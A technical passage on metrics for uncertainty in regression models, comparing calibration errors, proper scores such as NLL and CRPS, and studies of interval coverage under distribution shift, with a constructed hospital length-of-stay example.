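$$\text{ENCE}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{RMV}_b-\text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}$$

Here RMV is the square root of the mean predicted variance. Dan Levi and colleagues proposed the formula in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019). *SAUC* (2024), a study of forecasts for cities and roads, uses even this name for something else, a comparison of RMSE with interval width.

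### One biased forecast under every formula

Suppose a model always states N(0, 1) but outcomes follow N(0.5, 1). The stated spread is right and the mean is half a unit too low. The central 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645, and its coverage is

$$\Phi(1.145)-\Phi(-2.145)=0.874-0.016=0.858$$

The central interval's coverage error is 0.04. Half of the outcomes should fall at or below the predicted median of zero, but only 31% do, an error of 0.19. The bias moves some outcomes out of the central interval at one end and others into it at the other, so the interval's coverage error hides most of the bias.

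An analyst who saw only the interval error might diagnose overconfidence and widen the intervals. The second column below shows the result of raising the standard deviation by 12%, so that the predictive distribution becomes N(0, 1.25). The errors use the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, with all cases in one bin because the predicted standard deviation is the same for every case.

| Measure | States N(0, 1) | States N(0, 1.25) |
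|---|---|---|
| Calibration score (Kuleshov and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Quantile coverage error | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Interval coverage error | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Signed interval error | −0.04 | −0.003 |
| Binned error (Küppers and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| ENCE | 0.12 | 0 |
| Expected NLL (lowest possible: 1.42) | 1.54 | 1.53 |

The wider intervals have almost exactly the right coverage at every level, and ENCE is zero because the stated variance now equals the mean squared error. But every forecast is still half a unit too low. The signs of the quantile gaps show the direction of this error, because too few outcomes lie below every quantile. The NLL barely improves because widening the intervals didn't correct the mean.

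The calibration score of 0.22 would be about 2.2 with 99 levels instead of nine, so a reader who doesn't know the number of levels can't interpret the score.

### The error of a perfect forecaster

A perfect forecaster also gets a positive error on a finite test set. With n independent cases, coverage at level c varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$, which is 0.03 for 100 cases at the 90% level. A normal error around zero has an average absolute size of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected coverage error is therefore

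$$\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}}\approx0.024$$

With 1,000 cases it is 0.008 and with 10,000 it is 0.002. The signed error averages zero.

With 100 cases, the biased forecast's error of 0.04 at the 90% level is thus hard to distinguish from sampling noise. That error reaches two standard deviations of the noise at about 200 cases, while the error at the median needs only 27.

Binning makes the noise worse. Splitting 100 cases into ten equal bins leaves only ten cases to estimate each bin's coverage. A perfect forecaster's binned error at the 90% level then averages 0.07, three times its error without bins.

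*Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) shows by simulation that ENCE has the same problem. For calibrated data, ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. With 5,000 cases and 36 bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an ENCE of 5%. For normal errors and k cases per bin, the expected value is roughly $1/\sqrt{\pi k}$, so 100 cases per bin give about 6%.

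Pernot's remedy is to compute ENCE with several numbers of bins, fit a straight line to ENCE against the square root of the number of bins, and read off the value at zero bins. For 13,885 predictions of molecular energies, the original study reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. Pernot's line gave 2%, still distinguishable from zero.

### Mean width and its alternatives

The choice between mean and median interval width can decide which of two models is sharper. Suppose one model gives each of 100 patients an interval of 6 days, while another gives 90 of them 4 days and the other ten 30 days. The second model has the larger mean width (6.6 days against 6) but the smaller median width (4 against 6). The mean misleads if a reader takes it for the width of the typical patient's interval. The median can hide very wide intervals, since it would stay at 4 days even if the ten widest became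 infinite.

Other studies average the predicted standard deviation or variance instead of the interval width. For normal forecasts, the 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the mean predicted standard deviation ranks models just as mean width does. Kuleshov and colleagues use the mean predicted variance, which gives more weight to the widest forecasts. Suppose one model predicts standard deviations of 1 and 3 equally often and another always predicts 2.1. The first is sharper by mean standard deviation (2 against 2.1) but less sharp by mean variance (5 against 4.41).

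None of these averages shows whether the intervals are wide in the right places. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds the coefficient of variation of the widths (their standard deviation divided by their mean) as a simple proxy for how much the intervals adapt to each case. Variation alone isn't evidence of quality, since random widths also vary. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead groups cases by interval width and checks the coverage of each group.

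Many authors divide mean width by the range of the outcomes so that they can compare datasets with different units. The range depends on only two cases, the smallest and the largest. If hospital stays run from 1 to 31 days, an average interval of 6 days has a normalised width of 0.20. Adding one patient who stays 121 days reduces it to 0.05, although the typical interval has not changed. Under distribution shift, normalised width can therefore fall because the target has more extreme outcomes. Dividing by the source's range in both settings avoids this.

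### Thirteen metrics on 26 datasets

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, tested how often such metrics agree. They compared 13:

- RMSE, sharpness, NLL, CRPS, the interval score and the pinball loss, a proper score for quantiles
- the calibration score, the expected coverage probability error, Küppers and colleagues' binned error and ENCE
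- coverage at the 95% level
- the uncertainty calibration error, a relative of ENCE that compares variances and so has squared units
- the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which multiplies normalised width by a penalty for low coverage

The 16 real datasets range in size from 164 cases on servo motors to 34,941 on energy use in the steel industry. The ten synthetic datasets have 1,000 cases each and no noise. For each dataset, the study trained an ensemble of five small neural networks, held out 30% of the cases for testing, and used ten bins or levels for metrics that needed them. It then ranked the datasets by each metric and computed the correlations between the rankings.

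On the real data, the first six metrics in the list ranked the datasets similarly. The next four formed a second cluster, though ENCE correlated only weakly with the others. Correlations between the clusters ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative, and one dataset had a very good result under the first cluster and the worst of all under the second. On the synthetic data, the only negative correlations were those of ENCE, which tended to rank the datasets in the opposite order from most other metrics.

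Wibbeke and colleagues say the metrics in the first cluster group together because they are based on proper scoring rules. But sharpness is in that cluster and isn't a scoring rule, since it ignores the outcomes. Units may be a simpler explanation. Five of the six metrics have the outcome's units, and NLL rises with the logarithm of the scale. The paper describes rescaling the inputs but not the outcomes. If the outcomes kept their units, even an excellent model would score badly on all six metrics for a dataset with values in the thousands. The small datasets also add noise. Servo, for example, has about 49 test cases, or five per bin.

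The recalibration test compares each model with itself, so it avoids the comparison across datasets. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the 16 real datasets and counted any relative change above 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse. An author could therefore present almost any of these recalibrations as a success by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

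Küppers and colleagues had already reported a conflict of this kind. In one test on a model that locates objects in images, they compared variance scaling, which multiplies all predicted variances by one constant, with isotonic regression, which relabels the quantiles. For example, if 80% of outcomes fall below the stated 95% quantile, isotonic regression relabels it as the 80% quantile.

| | NLL | Binned coverage error | ENCE | Uncertainty calibration error |
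|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 3.053 | 0.040 | 0.454 | 19.7 |
| Variance scaling | 2.962 | 0.061 | 0.175 | 3.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.895 | 0.017 | 0.303 | 39.2 |

Variance scaling does better on both measures of variance but worse on coverage, where it does worse even than no recalibration. The model's errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so no single normal distribution could match both their variance and their quantiles. Küppers and colleagues recommend isotonic regression for users who need quantiles, and normal recalibration for users whose next processing step requires a mean and a variance.

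### The deliberate miscalibration test

To find out which metrics are right when they disagree, Wibbeke and colleagues constructed predictions with known errors. They took the real outcomes y, drew each prediction from $N(y,\hat\sigma^2)$ and stated the same $\hat\sigma$ as its uncertainty. They then damaged the predictions in four ways:

1. They multiplied all standard deviations by 0.9.
2. They multiplied the standard deviations by factors from 0.9 to 1.1.
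3. They multiplied all means by 0.9.
4. They multiplied the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9.

A metric passed if it worsened by at least 3%. The second cluster almost always detected the first kind of damage, while the proper scores generally missed it. Wibbeke and colleagues consider the fourth kind the most realistic and repeated that test 100 times. CWC, ENCE and the uncertainty calibration error detected the damage most reliably, and NLL was the only dependable proper score. Other metrics in the second cluster improved on about half of the datasets. They conclude that CWC was the most reliable metric and recommend ENCE as the best practical choice, on test sets of at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

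The 3% threshold, however, favours metrics whose ideal value is zero. When a normal forecast's standard deviation is 10% too small, its expected NLL rises from 1.419 to 1.431, or 0.8%, and its CRPS rises by 0.3%, so neither reaches the threshold. With 100 cases per bin, the same error raises ENCE from about 0.06 to 0.12, or 100%. Whether NLL reaches the threshold also depends on the unit of measurement, because changing the unit shifts the starting value, and the same absolute rise is a large percentage of a value close to zero.

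The third kind of damage isn't always damage. Wibbeke and colleagues report that most proper scores mistook it for an improvement. If an outcome is y and the prediction scatters around it with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error after multiplication by 0.9 is

$$0.01\,y^2+0.81\,\sigma^2$$

This is less than the original σ² whenever y is within 4.36σ of zero. For y = 3 and σ = 1, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.90 and the CRPS falls by 5%. In such cases, the better proper scores reflect better predictions. The original predictions have correct coverage but aren't auto-calibrated. An unusually high prediction is partly high by chance, so shrinking it can bring it closer to the outcome.

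The formula for $\hat\sigma$ also favors the recommended metrics. It adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the outcome's range to a baseline of about the same size. For outcomes with a range in the hundreds, the sum is negative in roughly 15% of cases, and the formula replaces it with a tiny positive constant. These predictions have almost no error and almost no stated uncertainty. Changing their means by up to 10% creates errors many times the stated uncertainty, which inflates NLL and ENCE and lowers coverage enough to trigger CWC's penalty. The test therefore shows that these metrics detect extreme overconfidence when it affects a minority of cases, but it is weaker evidence that they detect ordinary miscalibration.

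### ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion

An experiment by Levi and colleagues provides independent evidence for ENCE. One network learned the correct uncertainties and another had random ones. After recalibration by Kuleshov and colleagues' method, the two looked almost the same on a check of interval coverage, but their ENCE values differed clearly.

ENCE can't detect missing information, though. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) points out that a model with the same uncertainty for every case can score zero if that uncertainty matches its overall error. The climatological weather forecaster does this and ties with the ideal forecaster. The number of bins is also a hyperparameter, although Wibbeke and colleagues praise ENCE for needing none. They found similar behaviour with 7, 10 and 15 bins, but Pernot's results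 mean that ENCE values from two studies are comparable only if both use the same bins, and preferably test sets of similar size.

CWC depends on a more arbitrary choice. With W for normalised mean width, $\hat c$ for coverage and c for the nominal level, it is

$$\text{CWC}=\begin{cases}W & \text{if }\hat c\ge c\\ W\left(1+e^{\eta(c-\hat c)}\right) & \text{if }\hat c<c\end{cases}$$

The constant η sets the size of the penalty for a shortfall in coverage. Wibbeke and colleagues use 50, the value its inventors proposed, and the study of conformal prediction for unfamiliar inputs gives 50 to 100 as typical. *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (2026) illustrates a modified version of the formula with values from 5 to 40.

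Suppose the nominal level is 95%. Model A has 95% coverage and a normalised width of 0.40, and model B has 93% coverage and a width of 0.15.

| η | CWC of A | CWC of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | B |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.56 | A |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.26 | A |

The ranking changes at an η of about 26, and nothing in the data determines which side of that value is right.

The formula also jumps when coverage drops below the nominal level. With 200 test cases, 190 covered outcomes give a CWC of W, and 189 give 2.28W. A perfectly calibrated model falls below the nominal level in nearly half of such samples. Intervals of zero width have a CWC of zero, the best possible value, even if they cover nothing. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a study of wind power, works from a version that adds the penalty to the width instead of multiplying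 the two, so published CWC values may not all come from the same formula.

The interval score avoids these problems, because the nominal level fixes its penalty and the penalty grows steadily with the size of a miss.

### A study that recommends a different metric

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, recommend the calibration score of Kuleshov and colleagues as the most stable and interpretable metric. They compared it with NLL and two measures of how well stated uncertainty ranks cases by error, but not with ENCE or CWC. They call a metric stable if it settles quickly as the test set grows. All four metrics had settled by about 1,000 cases, the calibration score soonest and NLL among the slower ones. Wibbeke and colleagues tested whether metrics react to damage, and the calibration score did poorly. The two findings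 are compatible because a metric can be very stable by averaging away the errors that matter.

Two of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues' experiments show the limits of their chosen calibration score under shift. In one, a model estimated how far each pixel moves between the left and right images of a stereo camera, and they added increasing noise to the test images. The average error rose from 1.01 to 5.50 pixels and the NLL more than doubled, but the calibration score improved from 0.266 to 0.169. This can happen if the stated uncertainty was too large on clean images and the errors grew to match it. The training method is known to produce distributions that are too wide, but the score can't confirm that this happened here, because it squares the coverage gaps and so treats distributions that are too wide and too narrow alike.

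In the other experiment, the training data had a gap that the test data filled. Both models failed there. An ensemble had an NLL of 36.4, and an energy-based model, which learns a score for each possible outcome, had an NLL of 31.2, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution. Despite its worse NLL, the ensemble had the better calibration score, 0.015 against 0.030, although it had scored 0.002 on a dataset without a gap.

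## Four models in a new setting, each best on a different criterion

In this constructed example, a hospital has to choose among four models that predict length of stay. All four come from other hospitals, so their predicted uncertainty may not suit the new patients. At the new hospital, each model's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and its predicted standard deviation is σ for every patient. All values in the table are in days except the NLL and coverage.

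| Model | Actual s.d. (RMSE) | Stated s.d. | Expected NLL | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.23 | 59% | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.68 | 90% | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.63 | 98% | 5.3 | 0.65 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.4 | 7.03 | 34% | 1.3 | 1.01 |

A has the lowest RMSE, B has exactly the nominal coverage, C has the lowest NLL and D has the narrowest intervals.

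All the entries follow from s and σ. With a mean error of 0, the earlier formula for the expected NLL becomes

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which for A is 0.23 + 2.00 = 2.23. The 90% interval extends 1.645σ to either side of the prediction, so its width is 3.29σ and its coverage is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{s}\right)-1$$

For A, this is 2Φ(0.82) − 1 = 0.59. The CRPS is easiest to calculate from an equivalent definition. If X and X′ are independent draws from the stated distribution, the CRPS for an outcome y is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|. Over all patients, X − y is normal with mean 0 and variance σ² + s², and the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected CRPS is therefore

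$$\frac{\sqrt{2(\sigma^2+s^2)}-\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}$$

The CRPS for A is (1.58 − 0.50)/1.77 = 0.61, the lowest of the four. The NLL and the CRPS therefore rank different models first, even though both are strictly proper. A third model, B, has the best 90% interval score, at 5.36, compared with 5.39 for C and 6.27 for A.

### Why the NLL favours C and the CRPS favours A

The two scores penalise large errors very differently. The table compares the penalties for one patient when A or C is wrong by a given number of days.

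| Error (days) | NLL of A | NLL of C | CRPS of A | CRPS of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 8.23 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 18.23 | 3.15 | 2.72 | 2.14 |

Under both scores, A's narrow distribution does better than C's for errors below about 0.8 days and worse for larger ones, but the scores differ in how much worse. The NLL divides the squared error by twice the stated variance. An error of 3 days is six of A's stated standard deviations, so this term alone is 6²/2 = 18. The CRPS grows roughly linearly with the error, and for the same error A's CRPS cannot exceed C's by more than (1.6 − 0.5)/√π = 0.62.

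About 0.3% of A's errors are larger than six of its stated standard deviations, compared with about 11% of D's. D's share is higher because six of its stated standard deviations are only 2.4 days. D's errors above that size account for nearly half of its NLL.

Recording errors can have the same effect. Suppose one patient in 100 has a wrongly recorded discharge date, so that every model's prediction for that patient is off by 10 days. A's average NLL rises from 2.23 to 4.21 and C's from 1.63 to 1.82. Their CRPS values rise only to 0.70 and 0.73, so A still has the better CRPS.

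An earlier table showed that, when only the spread of a normal forecast is wrong, the CRPS penalizes doubling it more than halving it, and the NLL does the reverse. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that the CRPS penalizes multiplying the spread by any factor more than dividing by it, whatever the shape of the distribution. The penalty for stating F when the truth is G is ∫(F − G)², which stays the same when F and G are swapped and doubles when both distributions become twice as wide. The penalty for stating double the true spread is therefore exactly twice the penalty for stating half of it.

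The NLL also gives the wider forecast a better score for exponential and Laplace distributions, but for the inverse gamma distribution it favors the forecast that is too narrow.

These preferences affect real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states. The four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the NLL than under the CRPS. The four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS, and one of them moved from sixth place to second. They also took 30 climate models and corrected their average summer maximum temperatures. In places where the predicted spread was too wide, making it too narrow by the same factor improved every model's average result under the CRPS. Where the spread was too narrow, making it too wide improved every model's result under the NLL.

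When shift seems likely, the best forecast also depends on the score. Suppose outcomes in the source have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster thinks that this will either double or halve in the target, with equal probability. Under the NLL, the best normal forecast has the average of the two possible variances, (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, which is a standard deviation of 1.46. Under the CRPS, the best standard deviation is about 1.15. Both scores therefore favor a wider forecast than the source data would suggest, but by different amounts. Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging, and point out that people have often recommended proper scores because they prevent it. Proper scores are guaranteed to prevent hedging only when the forecaster states the full distribution they believe in, which here is a mixture of the two possibilities.

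### Rescaling each model to its actual errors

The hospital might be able to adjust the models before using them. Suppose it multiplies each model's stated standard deviation by a constant, so that the result matches the model's actual errors. All four models then have 90% coverage, and the hospital can compare their interval widths fairly.

| Model | Multiplier | RMSE | Width | Expected NLL | Expected CRPS |
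|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.69 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.51 | 0.62 |
| B | 1 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| D | 3.75 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

Every column now gives the same ranking. D had the narrowest intervals only because it was overconfident, and it now has the widest. The scores agree because the expected score of a normal forecast with the right spread depends only on that spread. Fishkov and colleagues list the formulas, and each one increases with the standard deviation, including the formula for the quadratic score, which is also strictly proper.

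The two tables rank A and C differently because the NLL penalizes a wrong spread more heavily, relative to accuracy, than the CRPS does. The wrong spread added 0.81 to A's NLL and 0.11 to C's. A's greater accuracy lowered its NLL by only 0.10 relative to C's, so C scored better. Under the CRPS, A's penalty for the wrong spread was only 0.02 larger than C's, while its greater accuracy gave it an advantage of 0.06, so A scored better.

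The agreement depends on three assumptions:

- **No bias.** If A's predictions were also a day too long, its RMSE would be 1.41 days, and rescaling would widen its intervals to 4.7 days. Subtracting the extra day would keep them at 3.3.
- **Constant spread.** Suppose C's errors had a standard deviation of 0.4 days for half the patients and 1.5 days for the rest, and that C stated the right value for each patient. Its RMSE would still be 1.10, but its NLL would be 1.16, its CRPS 0.54 and its mean width 3.1 days. C would beat A on all three despite its larger errors, because it would know which patients were hard to predict.
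- **The same shape.** If the errors followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, a normal forecast with the right standard deviation would still cover 90% of outcomes with its 90% intervals. Its 50% intervals, however, would cover 61%.

The multipliers also come from outcomes in the target. When the hospital first receives the models, it doesn't know that A needs a multiplier of 2 and C a multiplier of 0.69, and it can't learn this from source data. The first table is the relevant one if the hospital has to use the models before any of its own patients have gone home. If it can wait for enough outcomes to estimate the multipliers, the second table is a better guide, provided that it tests the corrected models on other patients.

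### Tabular foundation models under several scores

Two papers from 2026 looked at how much the choice of score matters for tabular foundation models. These are pretrained networks that use the labelled rows of a new table as examples and predict the remaining rows without further training. Many predict whole distributions.

The first paper, by Landsgesell and colleagues, includes a simple example that ranks five models by the energy score, a family of scores with a parameter β between 0 and 2. The CRPS is the case β = 1, and for a forecast of a single value the score is the absolute error raised to the power β. One model predicts a curve with a constant error of 0.1. Another is exactly right except on a fifteenth of the range, where it is off by 2. With β = 0.2, the second model ranks first. The constant-error model overtakes it at about β = 0.9, and with β = 2, which gives the squared error,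 the second model drops to fourth.

The main experiments continued the training of one foundation model, TabPFN 2.5, with a different score each time. Often, a version did not do best on the score used to train it. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value of β, while versions trained with larger values were not consistently the best at those values. Training on squared error lowered the RMSE by only about 1% on average. The paper suggests that the length of training and the size of the model may contribute to these results, but its experiments don't separate their effects.

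In the second paper, *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) benchmarked 51 models on 101 datasets. They split each dataset at random into five parts and tested on each part in turn, with at most 2,400 rows for training and 600 for testing. They then ranked the models on each dataset and averaged the ranks. The table shows a selection, and lower numbers are better.

| Model | RMSE | CRPS | 90% interval score |
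|---|---|---|---|
| ExaOneTabular | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN 3 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| TabPFN 2.5, further trained on squared error | 14.1 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| TabPFN 2.6 | 18.1 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| TabICLv2 with conformal prediction added | 23.2 | 32.0 | 33.7 |

The same three models lead under all three measures, so any one measure is enough to pick a winner. The order changes further down the ranking. The version of TabPFN 2.5 trained on squared error is 5th by RMSE, 14th by CRPS and 18th by interval score. However, its average rank changes by less than 2, and two models' average ranks have to differ by about 8 to be significantly different under the benchmark's own test.

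The conformal version of TabICLv2 is a clearer case of a decline that RMSE understates. It trails the original by 7 ranks on RMSE but by 21 on the interval score. TabICLv2's coverage was already close to nominal, so the conformal step had little to correct, and Landsgesell and colleagues think it damaged a distribution the model had learned by training on the CRPS.

The paper classifies the difference in CRPS between this conformal version and the leading model as "negligible". That label is misleading because it is based on an effect size that divides the difference between two models by the variation in scores across datasets, which differ in units and difficulty. Even a consistent difference between models can therefore look tiny.

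Neither paper mainly tests distribution shift. With random splits, the training and test rows come from the same distribution, so a good model's predicted spread should roughly match its errors. This case resembles the rescaled table more than the first one, which may be why the ranking of the leading models hardly changes. The benchmark gives little reason to expect the same agreement at a new hospital.

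### Choosing a score by its use

One way to choose a score is to work out what errors cost. Suppose the hospital reserves each bed for a number of days in advance. Every unused day costs 1, and every day by which the reservation falls short costs k. The best reservation is then the quantile at level k/(k + 1), which is the median if k is 1 and the 90% quantile if k is 9. If the model adds a days to its point prediction to reach that quantile, the expected cost is

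$$a+(k+1)\left[s\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac as\right)-a\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac as\right)\right)\right]$$

The table gives this cost for the four original models, before any rescaling.

| Cost of a day short | Quantile reserved | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.22 | 2.28 | 2.18 | 4.28 |
| 99 | 99% | 7.21 | 3.46 | 3.73 | 25.40 |

Model A leads to the lowest cost when both kinds of error cost the same. C does slightly better when a day short costs nine times as much, and B does best when it costs 99 times as much. A hospital that knows its costs can use them directly as its score, without deciding whether the NLL or the CRPS is better in general. The 2023 paper *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* also treats a scoring rule as the loss function of a decision problem.

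The standard scores also weight errors in particular ways. At each end of the interval, the 90% interval score weights errors by a ratio of 19 to 1, with the larger weight on outcomes that fall outside. The CRPS averages over all quantile levels with equal weight, so it suits a hospital with no particular ratio in mind. Weighted versions emphasize one tail, which would suit a hospital concerned mainly about long stays. The NLL is harder to describe with weights like these. It becomes infinite if an outcome occurs to which the model gave zero probability. Buchweitz and colleagues report that some statisticians value this because it forces forecasters to consider every possibility, while others object that it makes the result depend on tiny and fairly arbitrary probabilities.

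Scores also differ in how they weight patients. Suppose stays after a stroke are ten times as variable as stays after an appendectomy. If a model understates the spread by half for both groups, the CRPS penalises the mistake ten times as much for the stroke patients, while the NLL penalises it equally. A model can therefore get a better average CRPS by specialising in highly variable patients, or by making no predictions for them if the comparison leaves out missing forecasts. In the Covid-19 data, only 28 of 71 forecasters submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks.

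There are good reasons to choose the score before anyone sees the results. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Gneiting argues that forecasters who know which score will be used can issue the best forecast for it. Otherwise they have to guess whether to report a mean, a median or something else. Choosing the score in advance also prevents a developer from trying several and publishing the one that makes their model look best.

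The case for reporting several scores is strongest when the consequences of errors are unknown or differ between users. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) distinguishes between a decision-maker who knows these consequences and one who uses the score only for ranking. A benchmark like ScoringBench is in the second situation because its readers will use the models for many purposes.

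Comparing models on several scores can also show when the choice of score doesn't matter. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* describes one forecast as dominating another if it does better under every score suitable for the quantity being forecast. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) reports Patton's result that, for point forecasts, suitable scores can disagree unless both forecasts come from correctly specified models and one uses only part of the other's information. Models developed at different hospitals will rarely meet those conditions. Still, the hospital can rule out D without knowing its costs, because D is last on the NLL, the CRPS and the interval score, and at all three cost ratios. To choose among the other three, it has to decide how much worse a day short is than a day unused.

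## Twelve methods on seven engineering datasets as the shift grows

The hospital's four models were invented, and the benchmarks of tabular foundation models used random splits. To test real methods under shift, researchers have to deliberately separate source data from target data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, which Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis published in October 2026, does this at three levels of severity. Two earlier studies had found that coverage falls under shift.

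### Earlier tests of coverage under shift

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, judged methods by both coverage and width. They first tested 95% intervals on nine regression datasets with random splits. Averaged over the datasets, a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, covered 96% of outcomes with intervals as wide as 1.9 standard deviations of the outcome. An ensemble of 40 neural networks covered only 63%, with intervals 0.5 standard deviations wide. Each network predicted a single number, and the interval ran from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of these numbers, so it measured how much the predictions differed but left out the noise in the outcomes.

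Kompa and colleagues tested shift only on image classification, where a model gives a set of possible labels and the width is the number of labels in the set. When test photographs from the ImageNet collection were blurred or otherwise corrupted, the ensemble's sets grew from an average of 13 labels to 105, but their coverage still fell from 97% to 92%. The other five methods' sets also grew, and their coverage fell to between 78% and 88%.

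Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested regression on eight image datasets. They adjusted every method's 90% intervals to contain exactly 90% of held-out source outcomes. On two synthetic tasks without shift, coverage on new images stayed at 90% or 91%. In one of these tasks, counting cells, coverage fell to between 50% and 59% when the source images contained 51 to 150 cells and the target images 1 to 200. On the six real datasets, the five main methods covered between 55% and 89%.

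Results on the source data could not show which method would still perform well on the target data. The table compares split conformal prediction with an ensemble of five networks that each predict a mean and a variance. The heart task is to estimate the volume of the left ventricle from ultrasound images. The source images show the heart at the end of a contraction, and the target images show it just before a contraction, when the volume is larger. The tissue task is to count the pixels that belong to cell nuclei. Its target images come from a different institution and are stained differently.

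| Task and method | Mean absolute error, source | Interval width, source | Coverage, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart: conformal | 11.2 | 47.5 | 60% |
| Heart: ensemble | 10.1 | 40.0 | 80% |
| Tissue: conformal | 218 | 994 | 84% |
| Tissue: ensemble | 197 | 1,109 | 55% |

The ensemble had the smaller source error on both tasks, but its intervals covered more of the target on one task and much less on the other. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the tissue result. They reported interval width only for the source, so we don't know whether the intervals widened on the target.

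They also let some models make no prediction when an image's internal features looked unlike those of the training images. This raises coverage only if the intervals fail more often on the skipped images. On the cell counts, one such model made predictions for 54% of the target images, and its intervals contained the true value for 89% of those. On the heart images it skipped 29%, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%.

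### The three levels of shift

Lawal and colleagues chose a shift variable for each of seven datasets, such as the age of a concrete sample or the outdoor temperature at a power plant. Under the most severe shift, a threshold on that variable separates the source data from the target data.

| Dataset | Outcome | Source under hard shift | Target under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Older |
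| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Naval | Wear of a turbine's compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Turbofan | Remaining life of a jet engine | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
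| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date |

At the first level, a random split, training and test cases both come from the source. The second level is an overlapping shift. Let z be the shift variable's distance from its mean, in standard deviations. Each case goes to the source with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}$$

and otherwise to the target. The probability is 82% for a case one standard deviation below the mean and 18% for a case one standard deviation above it. Both groups therefore cover the whole range, but high values are more common in the target. The third level, hard shift, uses the thresholds in the table.

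The type of hard shift differs between datasets. On the first five, the shift variable is one of the model's inputs, and every target case lies beyond the source's range, so the model has to extrapolate. On the turbofan and air-quality data, the source and target inputs overlap widely but their relation to the outcome changes, which is conditional shift. In the air-quality data, at most 1.6% of target cases lie outside the source's range on any single input, but winter weather and ageing sensors change the relation between sensor readings and carbon monoxide.

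The overlapping shift is a pure covariate shift only on the first five datasets. The turbofan version adds 20% of the engines from the dataset with fan faults to the source and keeps the rest as the target. The air-quality version selects data by date. Neither the fault type nor the date is an input to the models.

### The methods and how the study tuned them

The 12 methods belong to five families:

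- Three Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about the model itself. They are a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network with a distribution over each of its weights, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction 100 times with random parts of the network switched off.
- A deep ensemble combines five networks trained from different random starting points. Each predicts a mean and a variance.
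- NGBoost uses decision trees to predict the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution.
- A quantile forest, a LightGBM model (also made of decision trees) and a quantile network predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles directly.
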